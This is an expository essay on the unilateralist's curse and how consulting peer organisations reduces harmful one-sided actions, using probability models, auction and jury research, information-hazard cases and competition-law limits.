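# Consulting peer organisations before acting, as a defence against the unilateralist's curse

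## How one optimistic organisation can decide for everyone

The unilateralist's curse arises when several people or organisations want the same result, any one of them can take an action without the others' agreement, and each relies on its own judgement of whether the action would help. One favourable judgement is then enough for the action to happen, so in effect the decision falls to whoever rates the action most highly, who has often overrated it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the standard account. One defence is consultation, in which an organisation asks others for their judgement and reasons before acting but still makes the decision itself.

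*Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* describes a simple hypothetical case in which ten advocacy organisations try to prevent the mistreatment of AI systems that may have morally significant mental states. In hard cases, each has a 90% chance of judging correctly whether a given step would help. AI companies then announce plans for a new kind of system that is more likely than its predecessors to matter morally, and each organisation separately considers whether to campaign to make the subject a contested issue in national politics. A campaign now might bring protection in time, but a later one would probably bring better policies because the science would be further along. Nine organisations correctly conclude that campaigning now would do more harm than good, but the tenth concludes the opposite and launches the campaign.

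Suppose ten organisations could each launch a harmful campaign, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to do so. On average, one of them will make this error, even though it is no more careless than the others. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the campaign goes ahead about 65% of the time. The organisations that judge correctly hold back, but this does not stop another organisation from launching the campaign.

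### The conditions of the curse

Bostrom and colleagues define a unilateralist situation as one in which each member of a group can undertake or spoil an initiative whatever the others do. The curse is the excess of harmful initiatives that results when each member acts on its own judgement. It requires that the members share a goal, so that "harmful" means the same thing to all of them. They must also be fallible and judge separately, each acting if and only if its own assessment is positive. The model also assumes that the action has the same value whoever takes it. This is seldom quite true, and the problem tends to be worse in practice because the organisations most prone to misjudge an action are also likely to carry it out badly.

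Real cases fit these conditions more or less closely. In 1859 Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two European rabbits into Australia, which many other people could have done but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Bostrom and colleagues present this as one of the clearer examples of a bad unilateral decision, but Austin reportedly wanted some hunting and "a touch of home", so it is doubtful that he shared a goal with the others. Their example from journalism fits better. Several news outlets have information that the public has an interest in knowing but that could hurt somebody, such as the name of a murder suspect whom the police have not yet charged. Each outlet weighs the public's interest against the possible harm, and if just one editor decides to publish, everyone can learn the name.

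The same mathematics applies in reverse when any one member of a group can block an action. Each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution, so the most pessimistic of them decides. Such a group does too little rather than too much.

Not every premature action does lasting harm. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument and asks where it matters in practice. He describes a researcher who, competing with many others, finds a promising anti-malaria molecule with possible side effects. The researcher should almost certainly pass it on, he argues, because the later stages of drug development exist largely to find side effects. A single overestimate is most dangerous when nobody can catch it later. The problem is milder when people can undo the action, but undoing it still takes effort, and the damage may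 occur before anyone notices the mistake.

### Five organisations and one harmful action

A small model shows how fast the risk grows. Five organisations are considering the same action, whose true value to their common goal is V, positive if it helps and negative if it harms. None of them knows V. Each investigates and obtains a reading, which is V plus a random error d. The errors are independent and follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so about two readings in three fall within 1 unit of V. Bostrom and colleagues also use five agents and the same error distribution.

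Suppose that each organisation acts whenever its reading is above zero. If the true value is −1, it acts when its error is larger than +1. More generally it acts when d is larger than −V. Write F(x) for the probability that an error is no larger than x. The chance that one organisation correctly holds back from a harmful action is then F(−V), and the chance that it wrongly goes ahead is 1 − F(−V). Because the errors are independent, the chance that all N organisations hold back is F(−V) multiplied by itself N times. The action happens in every other case, so the chance that at least one organisation wrongly acts is

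P = 1 − F(−V)^N

For V = −1, the normal distribution gives F(1) = 0.841, so a single organisation takes the harmful action 16% of the time. With five organisations, at least one takes it 58% of the time. The table shows the formula's results for other cases.

| Organisations able to act | Mildly harmful (V = −0.5) | Harmful (V = −1) | Very harmful (V = −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 16% | 2% |
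| 2 | 52% | 29% | 4% |
| 4 | 77% | 49.9% | 9% |
| 5 | 84% | 58% | 11% |
| 10 | 98% | 82% | 21% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 97% | 37% |

(Bostrom and colleagues write that at V = −1 the risk passes 50% with four agents. The exact figure falls just short, and the fifth agent carries it over.)

Each column climbs towards 100%. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, contains the short proof. If F(−V) is below 1, multiplying it by itself N times gives a number that shrinks towards zero as N grows, so P approaches 1. The only exception is an action so bad that no possible error could make it look good. F(−V) is then exactly 1, and nobody ever acts. The number of actors can also grow very quickly when an action becomes cheap. Armstrong gives the example of spraying sulphates into the stratosphere to cool the planet. If most cities, as well as most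 countries, could afford it, he writes, somebody would almost certainly start, even if most of the world thought it a terrible idea.

The organisations in the model are all unselfish and want to act only if V is positive. Their readings of V are right on average. The tilt towards action comes entirely from the rule that one organisation's decision to act is enough, however many others decide against it. An optimistic bias would add to the danger, but it is a separate problem, because it could mislead even an organisation with no peers. Such a bias is likely in practice, since people tend to overrate their own ideas. A general pessimism would make action less likely and might roughly cancel the curse for some group sizes.

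An advantage of the rule is that a group whose members act freely hardly ever misses a good opportunity. If the action is good, with V = +1, a single organisation working alone would reject it 16% of the time, but the chance that all five reject it is about one in ten thousand. A remedy for the curse has to reduce the harmful actions without giving up too much of that advantage.

### What a prior corrects and what it leaves alone

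So far each organisation has taken its reading at face value. A more careful organisation would combine the reading with its prior, which is what it had reason to expect before investigating. In the five-organisation example, the prior for V has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Actions of this kind are as likely to harm as to help, and most have values between −1 and +1.

A high reading may come from a good action, a large positive error, or both, and the organisation cannot tell how much each contributed. In this example the true values vary as widely as the errors, so the sensible assumption is that each contributed half. The organisation's estimate is the action's expected value given the prior and whatever readings it has. A reading of +1.2 therefore gives an estimate of +0.6, and the organisation should still think there is about a 20% chance that the action is harmful.

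This correction is real, but it does not reduce the curse, because half of a positive number is still positive. Every organisation that would have acted on its raw reading also acts on its estimate, so the 58% figure does not change. A prior with a mean below zero would screen out some weak readings, but it would represent a general doubt about actions of this type, which the organisation would need even if it were the only one able to act.

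The estimate of +0.6 leaves out what the other four organisations found. If none of them has acted, their readings were probably negative. An organisation can take account of this without speaking to them by evaluating the action on the assumption that nobody else would take it. This is called conditioning on being decisive. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows that fully rational organisations would not simply follow their own readings, and so would avoid the mistake that the formula predicts is inevitable in large groups. They would still make more mistakes than if they decided by majority vote.

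### The same mistake in auctions

Economists knew of a close relative of the curse, the "winner's curse", long before the unilateralist's curse was named in ethics. Thaler's *The Winner's Curse* (1988) recounts how Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, described it in 1971. Many companies bid for the right to drill on a piece of land, and the oil under it is worth the same to all of them. Their experts' estimates are right on average but vary widely. The company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most, so it wins and then finds less oil than it expected. The auctions a company wins are not a random sample of its bids, as Thaler and Imas note in *Economics anomalies are interesting to read about, but do they matter?* (2025), because it wins where its geologists were most optimistic.

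Bazerman and Samuelson (1983) produced the effect in a classroom experiment, reported in *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize*. They auctioned coins and paper clips to 419 business students at Boston University, in 48 auctions. Each lot was worth $8.00, which the students did not know. As a group the students were too pessimistic, with an average estimate of $5.13, yet the average winning bid was $10.01, so the average winner lost $2.01. In 22 of the 48 auctions, however, the typical winning bid was below $8.00.

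Evidence from real oil leases is more mixed. Thaler reports that Mead, Moseidjord and Sorensen found an average loss on 1,223 leases in the Gulf of Mexico. He also reports that Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau, using different assumptions about prices and interest, calculated that the companies would have made profits. Even by the second calculation, 12 of the 18 main bidders would have earned more by bidding lower.

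The winner's curse harms the bidder, which wants the lease for itself and loses its own money. An organisation in a unilateralist situation is trying to serve a goal that others share, and its mistake harms all of them. It may also have less warning. A bidder knows that it is in an auction, but an organisation with a promising plan may not know that four others looked at the same plan last year and quietly dropped it.

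Eyster and Rabin (2005) offer an explanation of the winner's curse, the auction version of the problem. In their model, people correctly predict how often others will act in a certain way but underestimate how closely those actions depend on what the others know. A bidder who sees low rival bids does not fully consider that the rivals may have had bad news about the oil. An organisation that sees nobody else campaigning on an issue could make the same mistake, assuming that others have overlooked the issue when they have judged it unpromising. The most direct way to find out is to ask them why they have not acted.

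### From the highest judgement to the average

Asking peers is worthwhile because a group's collective judgement can be very good even when its most extreme judgement is very bad. The classic result is the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes it as a theorem about majority votes between two options, such as guilty and innocent. It assumes that the voters are competent, meaning that each is more likely to be right than wrong, and that they judge independently. Another survey with the same title, *Jury theorems*, distinguishes two typical conclusions of such theorems: larger groups are more likely than smaller ones to choose correctly, and the chance of a correct majority tends towards certainty as the group grows.

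The ten advocacy organisations meet these assumptions. The chance that at least one of them is wrong is 65%, but the chance that half or more are wrong is below 0.2%. Together, the organisations had the information needed for a good decision, but the procedure that led to the campaign used almost none of it.

Bostrom and colleagues state the theorem for numerical estimates and call the unilateralist's curse, in a sense, its obverse. As a group grows, the average of its independent estimates moves closer to the true value, while the highest estimate moves further above it. If errors have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is on average 0.56 above the true value in a group of two, 1.16 in a group of five and 1.54 in a group of ten. In the five-organisation example with V = −1, the most optimistic organisation's estimate therefore averages about +0.16, just enough to make a harmful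 action look worthwhile. The average of all five estimates would be above zero only about 1% of the time.

An organisation that asks its peers and gives their answers some weight moves its own judgement away from the highest estimate and towards the average. How much this helps depends on how independent the organisations' errors are, because averaging does not reduce a mistake that all five share.

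### Where consultation stands among the remedies

Bostrom and colleagues propose a general rule, the principle of conformity. Anyone acting for the common good in a unilateralist situation should become less willing to act alone (or to block alone), by enough to remove the group's expected excess of such actions if everyone did the same. The principle doesn't specify how to do this, but the paper describes three methods. In collective deliberation, members share their data and reasoning in the hope of resolving their disagreement. In the meta-rationality model, each member adjusts its beliefs to allow for its own fallibility and the others' opinions. A sufficiently rational member can do this without any communication, by conditioning on its own choice being decisive. In moral deference, which Bostrom and colleagues summarise as "comply in action, defy in thought", a member may keep its beliefs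 but leaves the decision to the group, an existing institution or another agreed procedure, such as a vote.

Consultation is mainly a form of collective deliberation, started by one organisation that is thinking of acting. It also helps with the second method, because an organisation can adjust its beliefs far more precisely when it has heard the others' opinions than when it has to guess them. It does not go as far as moral deference, because the organisation that asks still makes the decision and may act against everyone's advice.

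In the 2013 version, Bostrom and colleagues call fully shared information ideal where it is achievable, and both versions list reasons why it often is not. Communication takes time and money. Group members may not know who the others are. Sometimes the risky action is releasing information, so fully briefing the peers would partly carry it out. And people who have heard the same facts and arguments can still disagree.

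The principle of conformity also faces a historical objection, which Bostrom and colleagues raise themselves. Much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals who ignored the views of their contemporaries. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents showing how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, and most of the officials with access to them presumably thought that he should not. If he had followed an imagined vote among those officials, he would have kept quiet. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful mavericks may be more memorable than failed ones, and that in a society with a strong habit of obedience the curse may have done some good by offsetting it. They also suggest that Ellsberg's relevant group may have been wider than the officials who could have leaked the papers. The objection is weaker against consultation than against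 deference, because Ellsberg could have asked his colleagues for their reasons, found them weak and leaked the papers anyway.

The answers help the organisation in two ways. The first is pooling, which combines the information or estimates of several organisations into one estimate. Suppose one of the nine sceptical organisations has heard from legislators that they would respond to a campaign by blocking a bill already in preparation. The tenth did not know this and could not have learned it by examining its own evidence more carefully. The second is error reduction, which makes the organisation's own evaluation more reliable. For example, a peer might read the tenth organisation's plan and notice that it has counted the same expected benefit twice. Correcting the mistake improves the estimate, even though the peer has contributed no new evidence about the campaign. *Digital minds advocacy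 and the unilateralist's curse* includes a second version of the story, in which the tenth organisation asks first, learns that the others all expect the campaign to do harm, and why, and drops the plan.

These two benefits call for somewhat different peers. For consultation, a peer is another organisation with broadly the same goal and the competence to judge the action, whether or not it could take the action itself. Philosophers who write about disagreement use "peer" more strictly. King, in *Disagreement*, describes an epistemic peer as somebody equally intelligent and equally well informed, and asks how often the people who disagree with us are our peers. A peer organisation may know more than the one that asks, or less, or may know different things. On the strictest definition, epistemic peers have the same evidence, so two such organisations can check each other's reasoning but have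 no facts to pool. An organisation with different contacts and a different history may fit the philosophers' definition poorly and, for that reason, give the most useful answer.

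## Deciding whether to ask, and what to do when asking is not possible

An organisation cannot consult its peers on everything it does. Most of its decisions are small or easy to correct, and consulting them takes up their time as well as its own. Consultation matters most when an action would be hard to reverse, when others could have taken it but have not, and when no regulator or reviewer would catch a mistake.

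### Signs that an organisation should ask first

Publishing a secret is a clear example of an irreversible action. Bostrom and colleagues write that until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had decided not to reveal it. The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, believed that this secrecy fuelled the Cold War by leaving nuclear policy to a small security elite. They worked out the mechanism themselves and published it, accepting that this might help countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa to build the weapon. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether publishing was a mistake.

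An organisation can sometimes learn more by trying a reversible action than by asking its peers about it. The risk is a long and wasteful struggle in which one side keeps undoing what the other has done.

The four governments' silence was also evidence, because each could have published the secret and chose not to. Inaction is usually harder to interpret. Other organisations may have judged an action harmful, but they may also lack the staff for it, expect somebody else to do it or never have thought of it. Their inaction is a warning only if they considered the action and rejected it.

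An organisation can often infer that others could act, even if it does not know who they are. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed that splitting uranium released more neutrons than it used up, so a chain reaction might produce an explosion of unprecedented power. He correctly assumed that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments and could release the same information. In general, an idea that follows from published facts and needs only ordinary resources has probably occurred to other people.

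The third sign, the lack of any later check, comes from Armstrong's 2016 reply. He points out that societies already have many ways to catch individual mistakes, or even benefit from them. A market economy depends on entrepreneurs who pursue ideas that most people think are worthless, and most of those ideas probably are. The curse is a fair warning to entrepreneurs that they are likely to fail, but it is no reason for society to discourage them from trying. Countries negotiating a treaty also exchange information and estimates, whether or not they have heard of the curse. Armstrong concludes that the curse deserves most attention where such protections are missing, and he names three areas.

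One is tail risk, meaning a small chance of an extremely bad outcome. His example is research that gives flu viruses dangerous new properties, where a virus might escape from the laboratory or a terrorist might use the published methods. When critics challenged this work, the researchers tended to rely on internal reviews, reviews by colleagues with similar priorities, and general arguments for the pursuit of knowledge. These tools developed for ordinary research problems, and there is little reason to expect them to work for rare disasters. Data on such disasters is also scarce, so people have to rely on theoretical models and reach very different conclusions. In the five-organisation example, doubling the standard deviation of the errors raises the chance that somebody takes a harmful action with V = −1 from 58% to 84%.

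Another is any area with weak regulation. In the 1920s governments had no efficient way to detect and control pollution, so there was no safeguard against the disastrous effects of leaded petrol. Armstrong argues that the fuel's designer should have taken much more care for this reason. Today a regulator usually exists, but corruption, mismanagement or too close a relationship with the industry may make it ineffective.

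The last area is new technology, which governments seldom regulate in advance, and rarely well when they do. The danger is small if governments can quickly control a problem after it appears. A large technology company, however, can give a product to so many people at once that it becomes too popular to ban, even if it badly harms some of them. Armstrong therefore thinks that large companies have more reason than small ones to distrust their first judgement. He also gives future artificial intelligence, not the systems of 2016, as an example of all three areas.

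His argument is persuasive where a later check works, as in drug development. But an organisation can easily assume that somebody will stop it if it is wrong. Before relying on a later check, it should be able to say who would examine the action, whether they would do so before the damage occurred and whether they could stop it. The flu researchers could have named their reviewers, but many of those reviewers shared their priorities.

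### What an answer is worth

How much an organisation gains by asking depends on how likely the answers are to change its mind, and on how much harm it avoids when they do. We can calculate this for the five-organisation example. Suppose again that an organisation has a reading of +1.2, so its estimate of the action's value is +0.6. It would act if it had to decide now.

Instead, the organisation could ask k peers, each with an independent reading as accurate as its own, and revise its estimate based on their answers. If the new estimate is still positive, it acts as it would have anyway and gains nothing from asking. If the new estimate is negative, it holds back and avoids an expected loss. The value of asking is this avoided loss averaged over all the answers it might receive.

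The calculation needs a measure of how far the estimate is likely to move. After its own reading, the organisation's remaining uncertainty about V has a variance of 1/2. After k more readings the variance will be 1/(k + 2). The difference between the two is the variance of the change in its estimate, which gives

s² = 1/2 − 1/(k + 2)

If m is the current estimate, the expected gain from asking is

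sφ(m/s) − mΦ(−m/s)

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a given point, and Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below that point. The table shows the result for three starting estimates. The last row is the value of learning V exactly, which is the most that consulting any number of peers could be worth.

| Independent peers asked | Estimate +0.1 | Estimate +0.6 | Estimate +1.5 |
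|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.118 | 0.013 | below 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.153 | 0.028 | below 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.184 | 0.045 | 0.001 |
| True value known | 0.235 | 0.078 | 0.004 |

With an estimate of +0.6, four peers have about a 15% chance of changing the decision, and when they do, the organisation avoids an average loss of about 0.3. A single peer changes the decision only 7% of the time. Asking is worth most when the decision is close and very little when the organisation already has overwhelming evidence. The formula gives the same gain for an estimate of −0.6 (using the absolute value of m), because the organisation might then learn that an action it had rejected was worth taking.

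These numbers are in the same units as V. If one unit is a benefit worth £1 million, asking four peers is worth about £45,000, far more than a few telephone calls cost. Delay usually matters more. A gain of 0.045 is about 7% of the estimate of 0.6, so consulting four peers is worthwhile if the wait reduces the action's value by less than about 7%. For one peer the limit is about 2%. An advocacy group whose plan will be just as useful next month has time to ask, but it may not if the legislature votes on Friday. If it does ask, it should ask all four at once, because that need take no longer than asking one. Consulting peers who share the same mistakes is worth less than the values in the table.

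### What the formula leaves out

The formula describes an organisation that is the only one able to act, so it takes no account of other organisations' silence.

Suppose the other four have all investigated the action, and each would have acted if its reading had been above zero. None has acted, so all four readings were negative. Given those readings, the action's expected value is about −0.49. The organisation believes it is about to do 0.6 units of good, but it should expect to do about half a unit of harm. By asking, it would avoid a loss roughly ten times the gain of 0.045 that the formula gives.

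If the other four have never considered the action, their silence is no evidence about its value, and the estimate of +0.6 is correct. The organisation usually does not know which of these is true, so it can usefully start by asking whether the peer has considered the action before and, if so, why it did not go ahead. Even a peer with no time to read the plan can answer this, and the reply may be more helpful than a fresh opinion.

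### When the question itself does harm

Asking can be dangerous when it involves an information hazard, a risk that comes from spreading true information. Bostrom and colleagues imagine scientists who have accidentally created an airborne form of HIV. Publishing the discovery could help others prepare defences, but it could also help someone build a weapon. A scientist who describes the virus to twenty colleagues to ask whether to publish has already spread some of the dangerous information.

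Rotblat's story shows how quickly this can happen. He first vowed to tell nobody about the chain reaction, but changed his mind when war broke out because he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb. According to Bostrom and colleagues, he then set off the British atomic bomb project by confiding in a few trusted colleagues. He later came to believe that he had overestimated the German threat, but by then he could not have withdrawn the information.

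Asking can also do harm by giving the idea to someone who will act on it. An organisation that alone has thought of a harmful action with V = −1 has a 16% chance of taking it by mistake. If it describes the action to four peers who could also take it, and each of the five then acts on its own reading, the chance that at least one takes it rises to 58%. If the five share their readings and act on the average, the chance is about 1%. The benefit of asking therefore depends on whether the peers will show restraint after hearing the idea. A peer that strongly opposes the action may also use what it has learned to block it, for example by warning the press.

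There are three partial remedies, and each makes the answers less useful. The first is to describe the action in general terms, for instance by asking whether laboratories should publish methods for making a virus more infectious, without naming the virus or the method. Peers can then say how such actions usually turn out, which improves the organisation's prior. But they cannot check the organisation's assessment of this particular action, and they may miss the detail that makes it unusually safe or dangerous.

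It can also ask only people who cannot take the action themselves, which keeps the number of possible actors the same. These people may know less about how the action would work in practice, and they cannot explain why those who could have acted did not. But they may be better judges in one respect. In discussing who should vote on such actions, Bostrom and colleagues point out that some organisations cannot act because they decided long ago that the action was a bad idea and never developed the means. An organisation that asks only those able to act will not hear from these organisations.

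The third option is a trusted intermediary, who learns the details, consults others or judges the matter alone, and returns an answer. Scientific journals have used outside advisers similarly. In the early 2000s, after two studies that some people thought could help makers of biological weapons, a group of journals agreed to screen papers for information that is easy to misuse and to seek outside advice on whether to publish them. An intermediary protects the details, but the organisation depends on that person's discretion and judgement. It may also receive only a verdict without the reasons, which makes it much harder to find an error in its own thinking.

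If none of these is safe enough, the organisation should not ask. The possible harm from a leak can easily exceed the value of a peer's answer, which is a few hundredths of a unit in the simplest case.

### Legal limits on what competitors may discuss

Organisations that compete commercially also have reason to be careful because competition law restricts what rivals may tell each other. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice explained their approach in their 2000 guidelines on collaboration among competitors, which they withdrew in December 2024. The FTC has since announced a joint inquiry into possible new guidance, and the agencies asked for comments by 24 April 2026 on topics including information sharing. They appear not to have issued a replacement by November 2026.

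Exchanges about technical facts are the safest, and those about commercial plans are the riskiest. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a note by lawyers, describes a 2014 policy statement in which the two agencies accepted that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law. The statement covered information such as the signs of an attack and the defences against it, not prices, output, customers, costs or strategy. It does not settle whether rivals may coordinate product releases. The lawyers advise companies to define any collaboration narrowly and to keep making their own decisions. Consultation fits this advice better than a joint agreement would, because it leaves the decision with the organisation that asks. But a company that asks a rival whether it should release a product in March has revealed a commercial plan,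 even if its motives are good.

In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), antitrust experts considered agreements between AI companies to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities for safety. Most opposed a special exemption, but many wanted the antitrust agencies to issue guidance, including replies to companies that submit a specific plan for review. One warned that industries have long adopted anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

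An intermediary does not necessarily solve the legal problem. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also restricts information exchanges between competitors, and the European Law Blog's *Collective compliance at the expense of competitive uncertainty?* explains that these can take place directly or through a third party, such as an online platform. In the United States, the American Action Forum's *Comments for the Record* describes the Justice Department's recent settlement with Agri Stats, which ran an information exchange for the meat industry. Agri Stats had allegedly distributed sensitive information that enabled meat producers to raise prices and reduce output.

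These cases are very different from ten advocacy groups comparing views on a political campaign. They are much more relevant to organisations that sell competing products, which should take legal advice before they ask.

### Deciding without an answer

An organisation may be unable to ask its peers, perhaps because the deadline is hours away. It can still take them into account by conditioning on being decisive, which means assuming that nobody else would take the action.

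The reasoning is familiar from the study of juries. In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) modelled juries that need a unanimous vote to convict. In such a jury, one person's vote to convict matters only if all the others also vote to convict. A juror who wants the right verdict should therefore consider whether everyone else believing the defendant guilty would be strong enough evidence to justify voting to convict despite their own doubts. They show that when jurors reason this way, the unanimity rule can lead to a high probability of both convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty, and that the probability of convicting an innocent defendant may increase with the size of the jury.

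In a unilateralist situation, by contrast, an organisation's decision to act matters only if all the others hold back, and their holding back is evidence against the action. The organisation with a reading of +1.2 can ignore the possibility that one of the other four will act, because its own choice would then make no difference. It has to work out what the other four's readings are likely to be if they all hold back.

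The answer depends on how cautious the others are. If they act on any reading above zero, their holding back means all their readings were negative, and the expected value of the action is −0.49, as before. The organisation would need a reading of about +3.3 to outweigh four negative ones. If the others act only on a high reading, their holding back is much weaker evidence against acting, because some may have had moderately favourable readings.

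Bostrom and colleagues calculate the threshold that gives the best results if every actor uses it, under the same assumptions as the five-organisation example. Each actor should require a reading of at least 0.54 if there are two actors, and at least 1 if there are four. The same calculation gives about 1.13 for five. An organisation whose reading is exactly at the threshold, and which assumes that all the others had lower readings, calculates an expected value of zero for acting. The reading of +1.2 is just above the threshold for five, so the organisation should act, but its expected gain is only about 0.02.

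The next table compares three policies for a harmful action (V = −1) and a good one (V = +1). Organisations can act on any positive reading, use the best shared threshold without communicating, or share their readings and act if the average is positive.

| Organisations | Harmful action taken: any positive reading / threshold / shared readings | Good action missed: any positive reading / threshold / shared readings |
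|---|---|---|
| 2 (threshold 0.54) | 29% / 12% / 8% | 3% / 10% / 8% |
| 4 (threshold 1) | 49.9% / 9% / 2% | 0.1% / 6% / 2% |
| 5 (threshold 1.13) | 58% / 8% / 1% | 0.01% / 5% / 1% |

The threshold prevents most of the harmful actions, but it also causes the organisations to miss more of the good ones. Sharing the readings does better in both respects. An organisation that relies on a threshold has to guess what the others know, and it cannot tell whether four others were nearly convinced or strongly opposed.

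### Why permanent silence is not the answer

The simpler rule of staying silent whenever others are silent is self-defeating if everyone follows it, because nobody would ever speak first.

Suppose that 15 organisations are considering an action that is equally likely to be good or bad, and that missing a good action is as bad as taking a bad one. Each organisation receives only a favourable or an unfavourable signal, which is correct 75% of the time. If each acts whenever its signal is favourable, an organisation's decision makes a difference only when the other 14 signals are unfavourable. In that case, even if its own signal is favourable, the chance that the action is good is about one in 1.6 million, so it should not act.

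The other 14 can reason in the same way. But if they all stay silent regardless of their signals, their silence contains no information about the action. An organisation with a favourable signal then has only that signal to go on, and it should act because the signal implies a 75% chance that the action is good. If every organisation reasons this way, they all follow their signals again, so the argument is circular.

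The way out is for each organisation to act on a favourable signal only some of the time. Let x be the probability that it does so, and assume that it never acts on an unfavourable signal. The others' silence is then mild evidence against the action, and the right value of x makes this evidence exactly cancel the organisation's own favourable signal:

0.75 × (1 − 0.75x)^14 = 0.25 × (1 − 0.25x)^14

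The left side is the probability that the organisation has a favourable signal and the other 14 do nothing, if the action is good. The right side is the same probability if the action is bad. They are equal when x is about 0.15, so each organisation should act on about 15% of its favourable signals. This is a mixed equilibrium, in which the organisations choose partly at random and none can improve the expected result by changing only its own behaviour.

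Armstrong (2012) proves a general version of this result in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*. If identical actors who cannot communicate find the best strategy for all of them to share, none can do better by departing from it alone. However, if the strategy involves chance, a single actor can change its probabilities without making the expected result worse. For example, if one organisation acts on every favourable signal while the other 14 keep to 15%, the expected result is no worse. Each organisation therefore has little reason to stay at 15%, but if all 15 act on every favourable signal, they will take a bad action almost every time.

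Even when everyone follows the rule, the results are poor. The 15 organisations take a bad action about 43% of the time and miss a good one about 18% of the time, so they are wrong in about 30% of cases overall, compared with 25% for one organisation deciding alone. Armstrong notes that actors might do better if somebody could assign them different roles, and here, naming one of the 15 in advance as the only one allowed to act would be enough. An organisation that could ask the other 14 for their signals, and followed the majority, would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

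Organisations with graded readings do better than this, because they can wait for a strong reading instead of leaving the decision to chance. To set the threshold correctly, they must know or estimate how many others could act. Bostrom and colleagues also assume that every actor knows the prior and the size of the errors, and knows that the errors are independent and that the others are using the same strategy. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that real people can usually meet these demands, partly because the value of an action is seldom a single number that everyone can compare. An organisation that cannot ask anybody can still apply the lesson roughly, by requiring a clearly favourable reading, and a stronger one if many others could act.

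Communication removes much of the need for this guesswork, including in juries. Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (2000) responds to Feddersen and Pesendorfer by adding mistrials and communication between jurors to the analysis.

Experiments suggest that people do some of this reasoning, but not enough of it. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), groups of three or six people made jury-like decisions. When conviction required unanimity, many people voted to convict even though their own information pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory predicts. The groups' final decisions matched the theory less well. In Holt and Sherman's 1994 auction experiment, whose results appear in *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026), bidders made larger errors when they had to account for what winning implied. When winning was a sign that the object was worth less, the best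 bid was about 3.00, but they bid 3.78 on average. When they could find the best bid without considering what winning implied, it was about 2.00 and they bid 2.03.

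## Choosing whom to ask and keeping their answers independent

The way an organisation consults its peers can easily bias their answers. If it calls a friendly peer, explains why it likes the plan and then mentions that conversation to the next peer, it may get five answers that repeat one opinion. The following order avoids most of this problem.

1. List the organisations and people who could judge the action, before approaching any of them.
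2. Choose those who are likely to know different things, and then keep to that choice.
3. Send all of them the same question at the same time, in words that do not show which answer the organisation hopes for.
4. Collect a written estimate from each, with reasons, and show the answers to nobody until everyone has replied.
5. Share the answers, let the peers discuss them, and ask each peer for a second private estimate.

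The organisation should also write down its own estimate before it reads the replies. These steps prevent only the dependence that the consultation itself creates, and peers with the same training or funders may already share the same errors.

### Choosing the peers and wording the question

An organisation that chooses whom to consult without a written list will probably think of its friends. A list makes it easier to include critics, organisations that considered the action and dropped it, and people who could never take the action themselves. For the campaign on digital minds, the list might include a group that lobbies the same legislature on another subject, a former legislative aide and a scientist who studies consciousness, since each would know something the others do not.

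Keeping to the list matters because an organisation can otherwise go on asking until it hears what it wants. Suppose that in the five-organisation example the action is harmful, with V = −1, and the organisation asks its four peers one at a time, stopping when one approves. Each peer has a 16% chance of a positive reading, so the chance of finding one that approves is about 50%. The consultation then recreates the unilateralist's curse, because one favourable judgement is again enough. A fixed list also lets the organisation see who has not replied. It should remind those peers, because one that dislikes the plan may prefer silence to writing an awkward letter.

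The organisation should leave its own estimate out of the question it sends to peers. Suppose again that V = −1 and the organisation has an unluckily high reading of +1.2. If it collects four private readings and averages all five, the average has about an 8% chance of being positive. Now suppose it tells the peers its reading first, and each peer replies with the midpoint between that reading and the peer's own. The organisation's reading then has 60% of the weight in the average instead of 20%, and the chance of a positive average rises to about 95%.

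It is reasonable for each peer to believe the midpoint, because two equally accurate readings deserve equal weight. The organisation errs by treating the four midpoints as four new readings.

### Reporting a first judgement

Skipper's *Wise Groups and Humble Persons* describes the same problem with votes. Two teams of 99 people compete in a game show with yes-or-no questions. On each team the captain answers first, the other 98 members see that answer and then vote, and the majority's choice becomes the team's answer. The captains are right 80% of the time and the other members 60% of the time.

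On one team, the members know that the captain is more reliable than they are, so they all copy the captain's answer, and the team is right 80% of the time. On the other team, the members ignore the captain and vote on their own judgement. Each of them is wrong more often than a member of the first team, but their team is right about 98% of the time, because 99 independent votes contain far more information than one vote copied 98 times.

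Skipper's solution is to separate what people believe from what they report. A member can believe the captain and still vote for the answer that seemed right before the captain spoke. In a consultation, a peer should likewise report its first judgement, even if it has since changed its mind. It can add its present view separately.

Independent voting does worse than copying the captain when the captain is much more reliable than the others. If the captain is right 90% of the time and the others only 55%, the group is right 90% of the time if everyone copies the captain and about 86% if they vote independently. With the others at 55%, copying becomes better once the captain is right more than about 86% of the time.

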